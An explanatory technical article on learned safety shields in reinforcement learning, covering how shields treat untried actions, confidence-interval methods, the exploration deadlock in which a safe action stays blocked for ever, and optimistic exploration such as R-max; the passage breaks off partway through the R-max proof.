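# Treating untried actions as unsafe: whether learned safety shields become permissive

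## What is a shield, and what must it assume about untried actions?

In reinforcement learning, a shield is a program that stops a learning agent from taking actions that are unsafe according to a model of its environment. This works well when engineers can write the model beforehand, but often the agent has to learn it from experience while the shield is already running. The shield then needs a rule for untried actions. The cautious rule is to treat them as unsafe until there is evidence that they are safe. But a blocked action produces no data, so a shield that follows this rule may never come to allow every safe action.

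### Reinforcement learning and safety specifications

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many episodes (runs from a starting point to an end), it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. To do this it has to explore, by trying actions whose effects it doesn't know yet, and exploit the actions that have earned reward so far.

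The safety problem comes from exploration. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* that an agent that learns only by trial and error has to behave unsafely to find out that the behaviour is unsafe. Subtracting reward for unsafe actions helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will avoid them, even after it stops exploring.

The standard model of such an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each pairing of a state with an action (a state-action pair), the probability of each possible next state. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a delivery drone on a grid. If the drone flies north from a certain cell, it reaches the next cell up with probability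 *p*, and with probability 1 − *p* the wind pushes it diagonally into a building.

A safety specification states precisely what must not happen. In its absolute form, the agent must never reach a bad state, such as a collision. In its probabilistic form, the agent may reach a bad state with at most a given probability, called the safety threshold. The probabilistic form exists because the absolute one can rule out too much. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) note in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a classical shield blocks every action with any chance, however small, of leading to a bad state, which may be most of the available actions.

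To apply a threshold, the shield needs a number for each action. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of reaching a bad state that any policy could achieve from state s, within a fixed number of further steps. For a bad state, V is 1. The risk of taking action a in state s is the average of V over the possible next states s′, weighted by how likely each one is:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

The shield allows the action if this risk is no higher than the threshold. The number of steps is limited because an event with a small chance at every step becomes nearly certain given unlimited time. The calculation also assumes that the agent will act as safely as it can afterwards. If it doesn't, the risks of several allowed actions can add up to more than the threshold.

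The choice of threshold affects how the agent behaves and how well it learns. In one of Könighofer and colleagues' drone experiments, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone in each cell, and the shield looked 20 steps ahead. The drone learned to fly the long way round the buildings with a threshold of zero, but flew between them with thresholds of 3% and 5%, keeping a little more distance than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and got higher reward with those two thresholds than with a threshold of zero or no shield.

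### Two places to put a shield

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe.

Pre-shields are simple to add to learning algorithms that accept a list of forbidden actions as an extra input, as several common ones do. Post-shields work with almost any algorithm, and even with an agent that has finished learning, but during training the designer must decide how to assign reward when the shield replaces the agent's action. The designer can punish the agent for the rejected action or credit that action with the reward the replacement earned. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training because the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

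Heck and colleagues show how to convert between pre-shields and post-shields. The choices that a post-shield leaves unchanged form the list of allowed choices for a pre-shield, and adding a rule for replacing forbidden choices turns a pre-shield into a post-shield. The distinction matters very little for learning about untried actions, because a blocked action is never executed under either type, so the agent never observes its effects.

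### Computing a shield from a given model

Shields came from work on reactive systems, programs that respond continuously to inputs. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought them into reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, using the absolute form of safety. Their method starts from the specification and an abstraction of the environment, which is a finite description of which sequences of actions and observations can occur. The abstraction may leave out detail, but it must include everything the real environment can do.

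The method combines both inputs into a two-player game. The environment player picks the next observation, the system player picks the next action, and the system player wins if play never enters an unsafe state. Solving the game gives the winning region, the set of states from which the system player can stay safe forever against any environment player. The shield allows exactly the actions that keep play inside the winning region whatever the environment does next.

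Their running example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither run dry nor overflow. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and each valve setting has to last at least three seconds. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. A level of 94 litres is itself safe, but three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, so the tank could reach 100 before the valve may close again.

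Alshiekh and colleagues prove that shields built this way prevent all violations and interfere as little as the abstraction permits. To prove the second claim, they construct, for every action the shield blocks, an MDP that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which taking the action creates some chance of a violation that no later behaviour can remove. If the abstraction leaves open whether an action creates such a risk, the shield therefore blocks it, even if the action is harmless in reality. Worst-case reasoning was thus part of shielding from the start, although the abstraction in their grid-world experiments was precise and left very little uncertain.

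The guarantee also depends on the model. The game counts any run in which the environment departs from the abstraction as a win, so the proof does not cover such runs. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield's guarantees always hold relative to the model, and that if the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe. They also argue that the need for such a model is unavoidable wherever the allowed actions depend on the state of the environment.

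Later work extended the guarantees to thresholds above zero. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their shield keeps the probability of reaching an unsafe state below the threshold during and after training, provided that the designer knows the safety-relevant probabilities. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that designers seldom know these probabilities in practice, and Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call the assumption generally unrealistic.

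### Taking the model away

An agent that is not given a model must rely on a record of its own experience. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) keep a table that counts how often each next state followed each state-action pair. Every count starts at zero. They assume that the transition graph is known, meaning which next states are possible after each pair, but not the probabilities. Tappler and colleagues do not assume that the graph is known.

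When a state-action pair has plenty of data, we can estimate its risk as a fraction, so 10 violations in 1,000 trials suggest a risk of 1%. For a pair with no data, the fraction is 0/0, which is undefined, so a convention has to supply the value. That convention can determine whether a shield allows the action, without anyone noticing. For instance, Galesloot and colleagues define one standard estimate so that an unobserved pair gets probability zero for every next state. They don't base their shield on it. If a shield did use this estimate, the probability of a violation and the probability of reaching the goal safely would both be zero. The shield would allow the action if it checked the first probability and block it if it checked the second.

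It is better to choose the default openly. There are three main candidates.

The shield can block untried actions. Tappler and colleagues do this for the shield that stays in place after training. Wherever the learned model has no entry for an action, they add a transition to an artificial state that violates the specification. Brorholt and colleagues use a softer version by default, in which the shield evaluates each action using the worst probabilities consistent with the data, and this worst case is very bad when there is little or no data.

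A shield can instead allow untried actions. During training, Tappler and colleagues fill the same gaps with the opposite assumption, that an action with unknown effects leaves the agent where it was. Their first shield, built before any data exist, permits everything. They explain that the stricter version would prohibit exploration. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) also allows actions that the agent has not seen before, because blocking them would prevent necessary exploration.

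A strict blocking rule may leave the agent with no allowed action in some states, so a shield can instead fall back on the least bad option. In such states, Brorholt and colleagues allow the action with the lowest estimated risk and any others within a small margin of it (one percentage point in their experiments). Könighofer and colleagues mention a predefined emergency action, such as braking or landing, as an alternative.

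The fallback's effect on an untried action depends on what else the agent has tried in the same state. If every action is untried and the model rates them all equally, they tie for least bad and the shield allows them all. If one action has a good enough record to meet the threshold, the shield doesn't use the fallback, and the untried actions stay blocked.

### Two ways to be wrong

Any default will sometimes be wrong, and the shield may then allow an unsafe action or block a safe one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues produced both errors in the same experiments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair. Shields that treated the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often earned high rewards, but with small and moderate samples they frequently missed the required level of safety. Shields that assumed the worst case met the safety requirement but earned lower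 rewards. In one Pac-Man environment with very few samples, the worst case was so bad that no shield could meet the requirement. Every pair in these experiments had some data. When a pair has none, the default alone determines which error the shield risks.

The errors also differ in how easily they are discovered. An agent that keeps taking a dangerous action will eventually cause a violation, which the table will record. But if the shield blocks a safe action, the agent never takes it, and the table doesn't change. Brorholt and colleagues note that their shield cannot distinguish actions known to be risky from actions about which too little is known, so it may block safe ones.

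A small example makes this concrete. At the start of each episode an agent chooses between two routes, and this is its only decision.

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Times tried | many | 0 |
| Reward | 1 | 10 |
| True rate of safety violations | 1% of episodes | 0.1% of episodes |

The safety threshold is 5%, which is also the default in the experiments of Brorholt and colleagues. The true-model shield, which someone could compute from the real probabilities, allows both routes because 1% and 0.1% are both below 5%. An agent using this shield would soon settle on B.

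A shield that must rely on the counts allows A, which has a good record, and blocks B if its default is to block untried actions. The least-bad rule gives the same result, because A already meets the threshold. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent then collects a reward of about 1,000 and causes about 10 violations, whereas B would have yielded about 10,000 with one violation. The cautious default therefore reduces both reward and safety here. If the default is to allow untried actions, the agent tries B and learns that it is safer and yields more reward.

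But B could have been dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues tested an environment with a similar choice between two roads, where the road with the higher reward was the risky one. Agents trained there without a shield learned policies that violated safety in about 40% of episodes. If route B were like that, blocking it would be right, because about 4 in every 10 trials would violate safety. Before the first trial of B, the table is the same whether B is safe or dangerous, with a long record for A and a zero for B.

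## How does missing data make an action count as unsafe?

A robust shield judges each action by the worst transition probabilities that fit the data, so it needs no special rule for untried actions. With no trials, the widest possible range of probabilities fits, so an action like route B looks almost certain to cause a violation.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the agent has taken an action n times, and k of those trials led to a particular next state. The simplest estimate of that transition's probability is the observed frequency k/n. To get a value even when n is zero, Brorholt and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues add a prior, which works like a few imaginary observations of every possible next state. For a pair with m possible next states and a prior of weight w, the estimate is

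(k + w − 1) / (n + m(w − 1))

Without data, this estimate gives each of the m possible next states a probability of 1/m. If we describe route B by two outcomes, a violation and a safe arrival, its estimated risk before the first trial is 50%, ten times the 5% threshold. So B starts out blocked even though the estimate involves no worst-case reasoning. With the weight of 10 that Brorholt and colleagues use, the estimated risk falls to 5% after 162 trials without a violation.

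Unlike a single number, a confidence interval reflects how much data lies behind an estimate, because its lower and upper bounds move closer together as data accumulate. The bounds are computed so that the interval misses the true value with probability at most δ, where δ is a chosen error probability.

One common method uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent observations strays from its true value. The interval runs from k/n − η to k/n + η, cut off at 0 and 1, with the half-width

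η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes four times as many trials. The width depends only on the number of trials, n, and on δ, so for the same n and δ, an action that has never failed gets the same width as one that fails half the time.

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution of k instead. Its upper end is the probability at which a result of k or fewer would have a chance of only δ/2, and its lower end is the probability at which a result of k or more would have that chance. In general the ends are quantiles of beta distributions: the δ/2 quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1) and the 1 − δ/2 quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k). If k is zero, the lower end is 0 and the upper end simplifies to

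1 − (δ/2)^(1/n)

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, illustrate Hoeffding's interval with a possibly biased die. If a face hasn't come up in five throws and δ is 0.1, its probability could be anything from 0 to 0.55. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same throws ends at 0.45. Meggendorfer and colleagues found that Clopper-Pearson needs fewer samples than Hoeffding for the same precision and does particularly well when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1. That suits shields, since the violation rates relevant to shielding are mostly small. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson. Galesloot and colleagues keep Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, but note that tighter intervals may be possible.

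A shield relies on many intervals, and one wrong interval can let a dangerous action through. Galesloot and colleagues therefore fix an error probability for the whole model, 0.1 in their experiments, and divide it equally among the transitions. With 100 uncertain transitions, each interval gets an error probability of 0.001, and the probability that all 100 intervals are correct is at least 90%. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that a state-action pair with two possible next states needs only one interval, because the two probabilities add up to 1.

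### From intervals to a blocked action

Together, the intervals define an interval MDP, which has the same states and actions as the real environment but gives only a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability. It represents every ordinary MDP whose probabilities fit within those bounds. Brorholt and colleagues keep the lower bound of each possible transition slightly above zero (at 0.00000001 for their Hoeffding intervals), so that all these MDPs have the same transition graph.

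The robust shield then computes the risk of each action with a pair of equations:

risk(s, a) = max over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

V(s) = min over actions a of risk(s, a)

Here V is 1 for bad states, as before. The first equation chooses the worst probabilities that the intervals allow, and the second chooses the best action against them. To solve them for a fixed number of steps, a program sets V to 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then applies both equations once for each step of lookahead. This procedure is called robust value iteration. (The shielding papers often work with the probability of staying safe instead of the risk, which swaps max and min.)

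An optimistic shield replaces the max in the first equation with a min:

risk(s, a) = min over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) · V(s′)

It still looks for the best action, but under the best probabilities that the intervals allow.

To find the worst probabilities, the program first gives every next state its lower bound. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the most dangerous next state and raising each one as far as its upper bound allows. For the optimistic version, it starts with the safest state.

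Take a drone whose action can lead to three places:

| Next state | V | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Intended cell | 0 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Windy cell | 0.02 | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Building | 1 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.84, which leaves 0.16 of the probability to assign. In the worst case, the building gets 0.05 of this and reaches its upper bound of 0.06. The windy cell gets the other 0.11, for a total of 0.14. The risk is then 0.06 × 1 + 0.14 × 0.02, or about 6.3%. In the best case, the intended cell gets 0.15, the windy cell gets 0.01, and the risk is about 1.1%. With a 5% threshold, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it, although both use the same data.

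If every interval contains the true probability, the robust risk can't be lower than the true risk, so every action whose robust risk is within the threshold is also acceptable in the real environment. Galesloot and colleagues prove that this guarantee holds at the confidence level of the whole model. But an action whose robust risk is above the threshold may still be safe.

### The zero-data rule

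Hoeffding's half-width grows without limit as n gets smaller. With an error probability of 0.001, it is still above 1 after three trials, so those trials don't narrow the interval. With no trials, every possible next state gets an interval from almost 0 to 1. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, similarly start with an interval from ε to 1 − ε for every uncertain transition, where ε is a small number the designer chooses.

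The worst probabilities within these intervals give almost nothing to every next state except the most dangerous one, which gets nearly everything. The sum in the robust equation therefore shrinks to a single term:

risk(s, a) ≈ the largest V(s′) among the possible next states s′

A pessimistic shield allows an untried action only if every next state s′ in the known graph is acceptable, meaning its risk V(s′) is no higher than the threshold. One possible bad state raises the action's estimated risk to almost 100%, however unlikely that state is in reality. An optimistic shield's estimate is close to the smallest V(s′), so it allows the action if at least one next state is acceptable.

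An earlier paper, *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019), uses the same idea to compute a lower bound on the probability of reaching a goal. It assigns each transition only the probability that the data guarantee and treats the rest as leading to the worst possible next state. An action with no data is therefore valued as if it always led to that state.

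The rule allows some untried actions. If an action has only one possible next state, the known graph fixes that transition's probability at 1, so no data are needed. The rule then allows the action immediately if that next state is acceptable.

But the rule also applies to the next states. A state is acceptable only if it has an action whose possible next states are all acceptable, and so on for as many steps as the shield looks ahead. When the whole table is empty, this is essentially the two-player game Alshiekh and colleagues used to build the first shields for reinforcement learning, in which the environment can pick any possible next state. V is then close to 0 or 1 everywhere, so thresholds of 5% and 50% block the same actions. A probabilistic shield therefore starts out about as strict as a classical one, and its threshold matters only once there are data.

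### When the transition graph is unknown

The zero-data rule is much stricter without a known graph, because any state could then follow any action. Without the graph, Ashok and colleagues assign a value of zero to whatever outcomes the leftover probability covers, as if they always led to failure. A shield using this rule would block every untried action, including harmless ones with only one real outcome.

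Trials help less here too. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that even a large number of samples can't prove that a transition is absent, since its probability may be very small. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, explain the difficulty with a coin that has come up tails every time so far. The probability that heads eventually appears is 1 if heads has any chance at all and 0 otherwise, and we can't determine which from any finite run of tails.

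A shield that looks only a limited number of steps ahead avoids this all-or-nothing jump, but small uncertainties still add up. Suppose an agent must take 100 different actions in a row and has tried each 1,000 times without a violation. With an error probability of 0.001, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the violation rate is about 0.76% per action, so the worst-case risk over all 100 actions is about 53%. If a known graph shows that none of these actions can lead to a bad state, the risk is zero and no trials are needed.

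The usual remedy is to assume a minimum transition probability, p_min. Every transition that exists must then have at least this probability, so a real one can't stay hidden for long. The chance of missing it in n trials is at most (1 − p_min)^n. For this to be no higher than δ, Ashok and colleagues require

n ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − p_min)

If δ is 0.001, this comes to 688 trials for a p_min of 0.01 and 6,905 trials for a p_min of 0.001. Route B's true violation rate is 0.1%, so only the smaller p_min would be correct for it. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues describe another test, which adds up the lower bounds on the probabilities of all the transitions observed so far. If the sum exceeds 1 − p_min, the remaining probability is too small for another transition.

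Someone still has to supply p_min, and if they set it too high, the shield may rule out transitions that exist. Ashok and colleagues consider knowing p_min a fairly light assumption in many applications. In models of chemical reactions, for example, scientists typically know bounds on the reaction rates.

Knowing the graph still gives much tighter bounds. Ashok and colleagues ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 benchmark problems. It narrowed the probability of reaching the goal to a range smaller than 0.1 on all 16 when they supplied the number of possible next states for each state-action pair, but on only 6 when they supplied just p_min.

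### How many trials would release route B?

Route B is a single decision with two outcomes, so its robust risk is the upper end of the interval for the probability of a violation. The shield allows B once that upper end is at most 5%. Suppose the error probability is 0.001 and B never fails.

With Clopper-Pearson, the condition is 1 − 0.0005^(1/n) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.0005) / ln(0.95), or 149 trials. With a Hoeffding interval centred on the observed frequency, the half-width must be at most 0.05, so n ≥ ln(2,000) / (2 × 0.05²), or 1,521 trials, about ten times as many.

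Observed violations delay an action's release. If B has an observed failure rate of 2%, Hoeffding's half-width must shrink to the remaining gap of three percentage points, which takes about 4,223 trials. The Clopper-Pearson bound would allow B's release after 500 trials with 10 violations.

| Interval | No violations, δ = 0.001 | No violations, δ = 0.0000001 | 2% violations, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
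| Clopper-Pearson | 149 | 328 | 500 |
| Hoeffding | 1,521 | 3,363 | about 4,223 |

The middle column shows a much larger model, where an overall error probability of 0.1 has to cover a million transitions instead of 100. The required number of trials only about doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of the number of transitions. The gap between the observed rate and the threshold has a much larger effect on the number of trials. Under Hoeffding's inequality, that number grows with the inverse square of the gap, so an action with an observed rate of 4% would need about 38,000 trials to pass a 5% threshold.

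Since B's true violation rate is 0.1%, it has about an 86% chance of completing 149 trials without a violation. One violation would raise the Clopper-Pearson requirement to 196 trials. So if the shield's designer chooses the tighter interval, B typically needs a few hundred trials at most. These counts assume the designer fixes the number of trials in advance. Kueffner and colleagues show that such intervals lose their guarantee when a program keeps recomputing them until the result looks good enough.

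Some methods give up the guarantee to release actions sooner. By default, Brorholt and colleagues use linearly updating intervals, a method from Suilen and colleagues. It starts with a prior interval, gives it the weight of 5 to 10 earlier observations, and averages it with the new data. With these settings, the upper end of route B's interval falls to 5% after at most 190 trials without a violation.

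### When no action passes

At the start of learning, there may be many states in which every action could lead to something bad. All of them then fail the threshold, and the shield uses the least-bad fallback, which allows every action a that satisfies

risk(s, a) ≤ lowest risk in s + κ

where κ is a small margin. The guarantee described earlier doesn't cover these actions. Galesloot and colleagues prove it under the assumption that every state has at least one action that passes, and use the fallback in practice when this is not so.

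Before the agent has tried either route, A and B tie at a robust risk of almost 100%, so the shield allows both. The tie can break very early. Suppose the designer uses Clopper-Pearson intervals with an error probability of 0.001 and a margin of one percentage point, and recomputes the shield after every episode. If the agent happens to take route A twice without a violation, A's robust risk falls to 97.8%, while B's stays at almost 100%. The difference exceeds the margin, so the shield now blocks B. With Hoeffding's inequality, the shield blocks B after four such trials of A. A's robust risk is still far above the 5% threshold, and the shield allows A but blocks B only because the agent has tried A a few times. Less frequent updates give the agent more time to try both routes. Brorholt and colleagues recompute their shield every 1,000 episodes by default, so the initial tie lasts for the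 first 1,000.

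## Why can a safe action stay blocked for ever?

A shield can block a safe action for ever because the block stops the agent from collecting the evidence needed to lift it. This exploration deadlock follows from three premises.

### The deadlock proposition

Take a state-action pair that the agent has not tried when learning starts, and suppose that:

1. Compliance: the agent takes only actions that the shield allows.
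2. Separate evidence: the only way to get evidence about the pair is to try it.
3. Blocking by default: the shield blocks the pair as long as there is no evidence about it.

Then the agent never tries the pair, and the shield never allows it.

The proof is by induction. Let N(t) be the number of times the agent has tried the pair in the first t steps, so N(0) = 0. Suppose N(t) = 0 for some t. Because evidence is separate for each pair, the shield has none about this one and blocks it by default. The agent therefore doesn't try the pair at the next step, so N(t + 1) = 0. Therefore N(t) = 0 for every t.

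The proof doesn't depend on the action's true risk, so the result holds even for a perfectly harmless action. It doesn't depend on the reward either, so increasing the action's reward doesn't help. *ActSafe* (2024), which presents a method for safe exploration, similarly notes that methods that explore in pursuit of reward don't address the need to enlarge the set of behaviour known to be safe. Convergence results don't help either. Brorholt and colleagues note that all their estimates approach the true probabilities as visits to each transition grow without limit, but a blocked pair is never visited.

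Route B satisfies all three premises once route A has a good record. The agent follows the shield, trials of A provide no evidence about B, and the zero-data rule keeps B blocked. B would need only 149 trials without a violation to pass the 5% threshold, but the agent never tries it, so the lost reward and the extra violations grow with every episode.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for the whole set of allowed pairs. It studies environments in which each action has one fixed result, but the agent's model may list several possible results. In a "feasible zone", every state is safe, and every next state that the model lists has at least one action in the zone. The paper shows that the largest such zone can grow only if the model's list of next states shrinks for some pair outside the zone,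 but the agent can collect data only inside the zone.

The zone can therefore grow only if evidence from inside it also applies outside it. Yang and colleagues assume that similar actions in similar states have similar results, so they no longer treat the evidence for each action in each state as separate. They note that the zone may still stop growing before it includes everything allowed under the true model.

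### How one untested step closes a region

Missing evidence about an action can block both that action and others that lead to it, because a shield also checks later steps.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells. It starts in cell 1, where it can wait or step forward. In cells 2, 3 and 4 it can only step forward. Cell 5 contains the reward, and the agent can stay there safely. The steps from cells 1, 2 and 3 always succeed. The step from cell 4 leads into a pit 0.1% of the time and otherwise to cell 5, but the agent has never tried it.

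The known graph is enough to work out what a robust shield allows, starting from the pit and going backwards:

- In cell 4, the only action could end in the pit and has no data, so its worst-case risk is almost 100%.
- In cell 3, the only action leads to cell 4 for certain, so it has the same risk.
- In cell 2, the only action leads to cell 3 for certain, so its risk is also almost 100%.
- In cell 1, stepping forward has a risk of almost 100%, but waiting has a risk of zero. The shield allows waiting and blocks the step.

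The agent therefore waits in cell 1 for ever. The true-model shield would allow every step, because the risk of walking the whole corridor is only 0.1%.

The least-bad fallback doesn't help here, because it would let the agent step forward from cell 4, where there is no alternative, but the agent never gets that far. The same induction applies as before, since the shield blocks the way out of cell 1 while the last step has no trials, and the last step can't get any while the agent is stuck in cell 1. If someone supplied data from 149 successful crossings, the estimated risk of the last step would fall to 5% and the whole corridor would open at once.

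The shield blocks fewer safe actions if the agent can go back. Suppose the agent can also step back from each of cells 2 to 5, and that this always succeeds. The set of cells that the shield lets the agent enter starts with cell 1, where waiting is safe. We can add cell 2 because the agent can always return from there to cell 1, and then cells 3 and 4 because the agent can always return from each to the cell before it. We can't add cell 5. It would be safe to stand in, but the only way to get there is a step that could end in the pit.

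| Step forward from | Possible next states | No way back | With a way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Agent never gets here | Allowed |
| Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Agent never gets here | Allowed |
| Cell 4 | Cell 5 or pit | Agent never gets here | Blocked |

In general, the block spreads back to the last state where the agent has an acceptable alternative. In a one-way corridor of 50 cells, that state would be cell 1, provided the shield looks far enough ahead.

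A short lookahead can let the agent try the blocked action by accident. In the five-cell corridor without a way back, the shield needs a four-step lookahead to detect the pit from cell 1. With only three steps, it lets the agent into cell 2, where it finds no acceptable action. The fallback then lets the agent walk on and try the last step. This produces the missing evidence, but the fallback would also allow the step if it ended in the pit 40% of the time.

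Data about other actions can also stop blocking from spreading. If trials show that an action leads into the closed region at most 3% of the time, and its other results are safe, its worst-case risk is about 3%, so a shield with a 5% threshold allows it.

### "Known to be risky" and "not yet known"

A robust shield uses only the upper end of each interval, so it can't distinguish a dangerous action from one with too little data. Suppose a third route, C, has led to 400 violations in 1,000 trials. With an error probability of 0.001, its Clopper-Pearson interval runs from about 35% to 45%. The interval for the untried route B runs from almost 0% to almost 100%. The shield blocks both routes and assigns B the higher risk.

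This ranking matters when the shield has to use the fallback. If B and C are the only routes available, neither meets the threshold, so the shield allows C, which has the lower worst-case risk. The agent then violates safety in about 40% of episodes. More trials of C won't change this, because C's worst-case risk stays near 40% while B's stays near 100%. The fallback can therefore cause a deadlock itself, in favour of an action already observed to be dangerous.

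The lower ends of the intervals would distinguish B from C. C's lower end is far above the 5% threshold, so C is almost certainly too risky. B's lower end is close to zero, so B could still be safe.

### Why experience corrects only one kind of error

If a shield wrongly allows route C, the error soon becomes clear, because five violations in twelve trials are enough to put the lower end of C's interval above 5%. But if the shield wrongly blocks route B, the deadlock prevents the trials that could reveal the error.

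Wrongly allowing an action can produce evidence of the mistake, which wrongly blocking it can't, but that doesn't make it less harmful. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that most exploration algorithms assume the agent can get from any state to any other, and so can recover from every mistake. A crashed robot helicopter can't recover. If the first violation destroys the agent, the evidence comes too late to prevent the loss.

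The same asymmetry is well known in research on how organisations learn. Denrell and March (2001) call it the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on one again, but won't jump on a cold one either (retold in Fujikawa, 2009, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Denrell and March show that repeating what has worked creates a bias against alternatives that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and new ones. Slower adaptation reduces this bias but also makes learners more likely to persist with bad alternatives. Updating a shield less often involves a similar trade-off, because a dangerous route also stays open for longer.

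Fujikawa tested the effect on 42 students in Japan, who chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. One button always paid 3 points. The other had an 80% chance of paying 4 points and otherwise paid nothing, for an average of 3.2. The students saw only the payoff of the button they pressed. On average they chose the better button 48% of the time, and three pressed it only once. Fujikawa attributes the result partly to the hot stove effect.

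The bias is weaker if a learner samples an unpromising option less often instead of blocking it. In an example from Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it isn't. The final estimate is −0.141 on average, and about 59% of the estimates are negative. This bias disappears as samples accumulate, but a strict block prevents further sampling, so the error stays the same size.

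Unlike Twain's cat, a shield that blocks by default can avoid a safe action for ever without having had a bad experience. It also differs from a simple learner that always chooses the option with the best estimated reward. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove that such a learner can, with some probability above zero, get stuck on a worse option for ever if its early results are misleading. The shield needs no misleading results to get stuck, and under the three premises the deadlock is certain.

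### What an escape has to change

Since the three premises together guarantee the deadlock, any method that escapes it has to drop at least one of them.

Dropping compliance means the agent sometimes takes a blocked action, but the shield does not protect it on those trials. Psychologists do something similar when they force participants to sample every option, which Fujikawa lists among the ways to control the hot stove effect.

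When evidence about each action is not separate, an agent can learn about an action without taking it. Fujikawa's list also includes showing participants what the other option would have paid. Slivkins and colleagues give the example of two options whose average rewards add up to a known total, so trying one reveals the value of the other. Moldovan and Abbeel consider it critical for safety that an agent can learn about state-action pairs before visiting them. In one of their simulations, an agent explores a grid of squares at different heights. It can drop down any cliff but climb only one level at a time, and it can see the heights of neighbouring squares. The agent at first avoids a diagonal move because it knows of no way back. After seeing more of the map from other squares, it classifies the move as safe.

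A shield that does not block by default must allow at least some untried actions. Where only reward is at stake, allowing even a few can make a large difference. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who each choose between two products after reading all earlier reviews. If every customer is pessimistic about uncertain products, there is a real chance that almost all of them end up buying the worse one. If a small fraction are sufficiently optimistic, the expected loss is much lower. Under R-max and UCRL, two standard exploration methods, the agent goes further and assumes the best about every action it has not tried enough.

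## Why do R-max and UCRL assume the best about untried actions?

R-max and UCRL assume the best about untried actions so that the agent will try them. If an action turns out worse than assumed, the agent's data correct the estimate. Researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. It solves the deadlock, but its guarantees hold only if the agent can recover from a bad trial. Both algorithms also maximize only reward, with no safety specification.

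### R-max: plan as if the unknown were perfect

Optimism about untried actions was already a common technique when Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) published *R-max*, but textbooks treated it as ad hoc. Their paper justified it formally. They state the algorithm for games against an adversary, and an MDP is the special case in which the adversary has no choices to make.

The designer supplies an upper bound on the reward per step, Rmax, and a number of visits, m, after which a state-action pair counts as known. The agent then works as follows:

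1. It starts with a model in which every pair is unknown. In this model, an unknown pair pays Rmax and leads to a fictitious state where every action pays Rmax for ever.
2. It computes the best plan for the next T steps in this model and follows it. T is roughly the time a good policy needs to reach its long-run average reward.
3. It records what happens. When a pair reaches m visits, the agent replaces the fictitious entry with the observed frequencies and computes a new plan.

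The agent always follows the best plan in its model, without separately deciding whether to explore or exploit. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that this plan either earns nearly the maximum possible reward or has a good chance of reaching an unknown state-action pair.

The proof compares the model with reality. Suppose the known entries are accurate, and let p be the probability that the plan reaches an unknown pair within T steps. The model never pays less than the real environment, so the plan's value in the model is at least the best value achievable in reality. The two differ only in runs that include an unknown pair, and there by at most Rmax. Therefore

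real average reward ≥ best achievable average reward − p · Rmax

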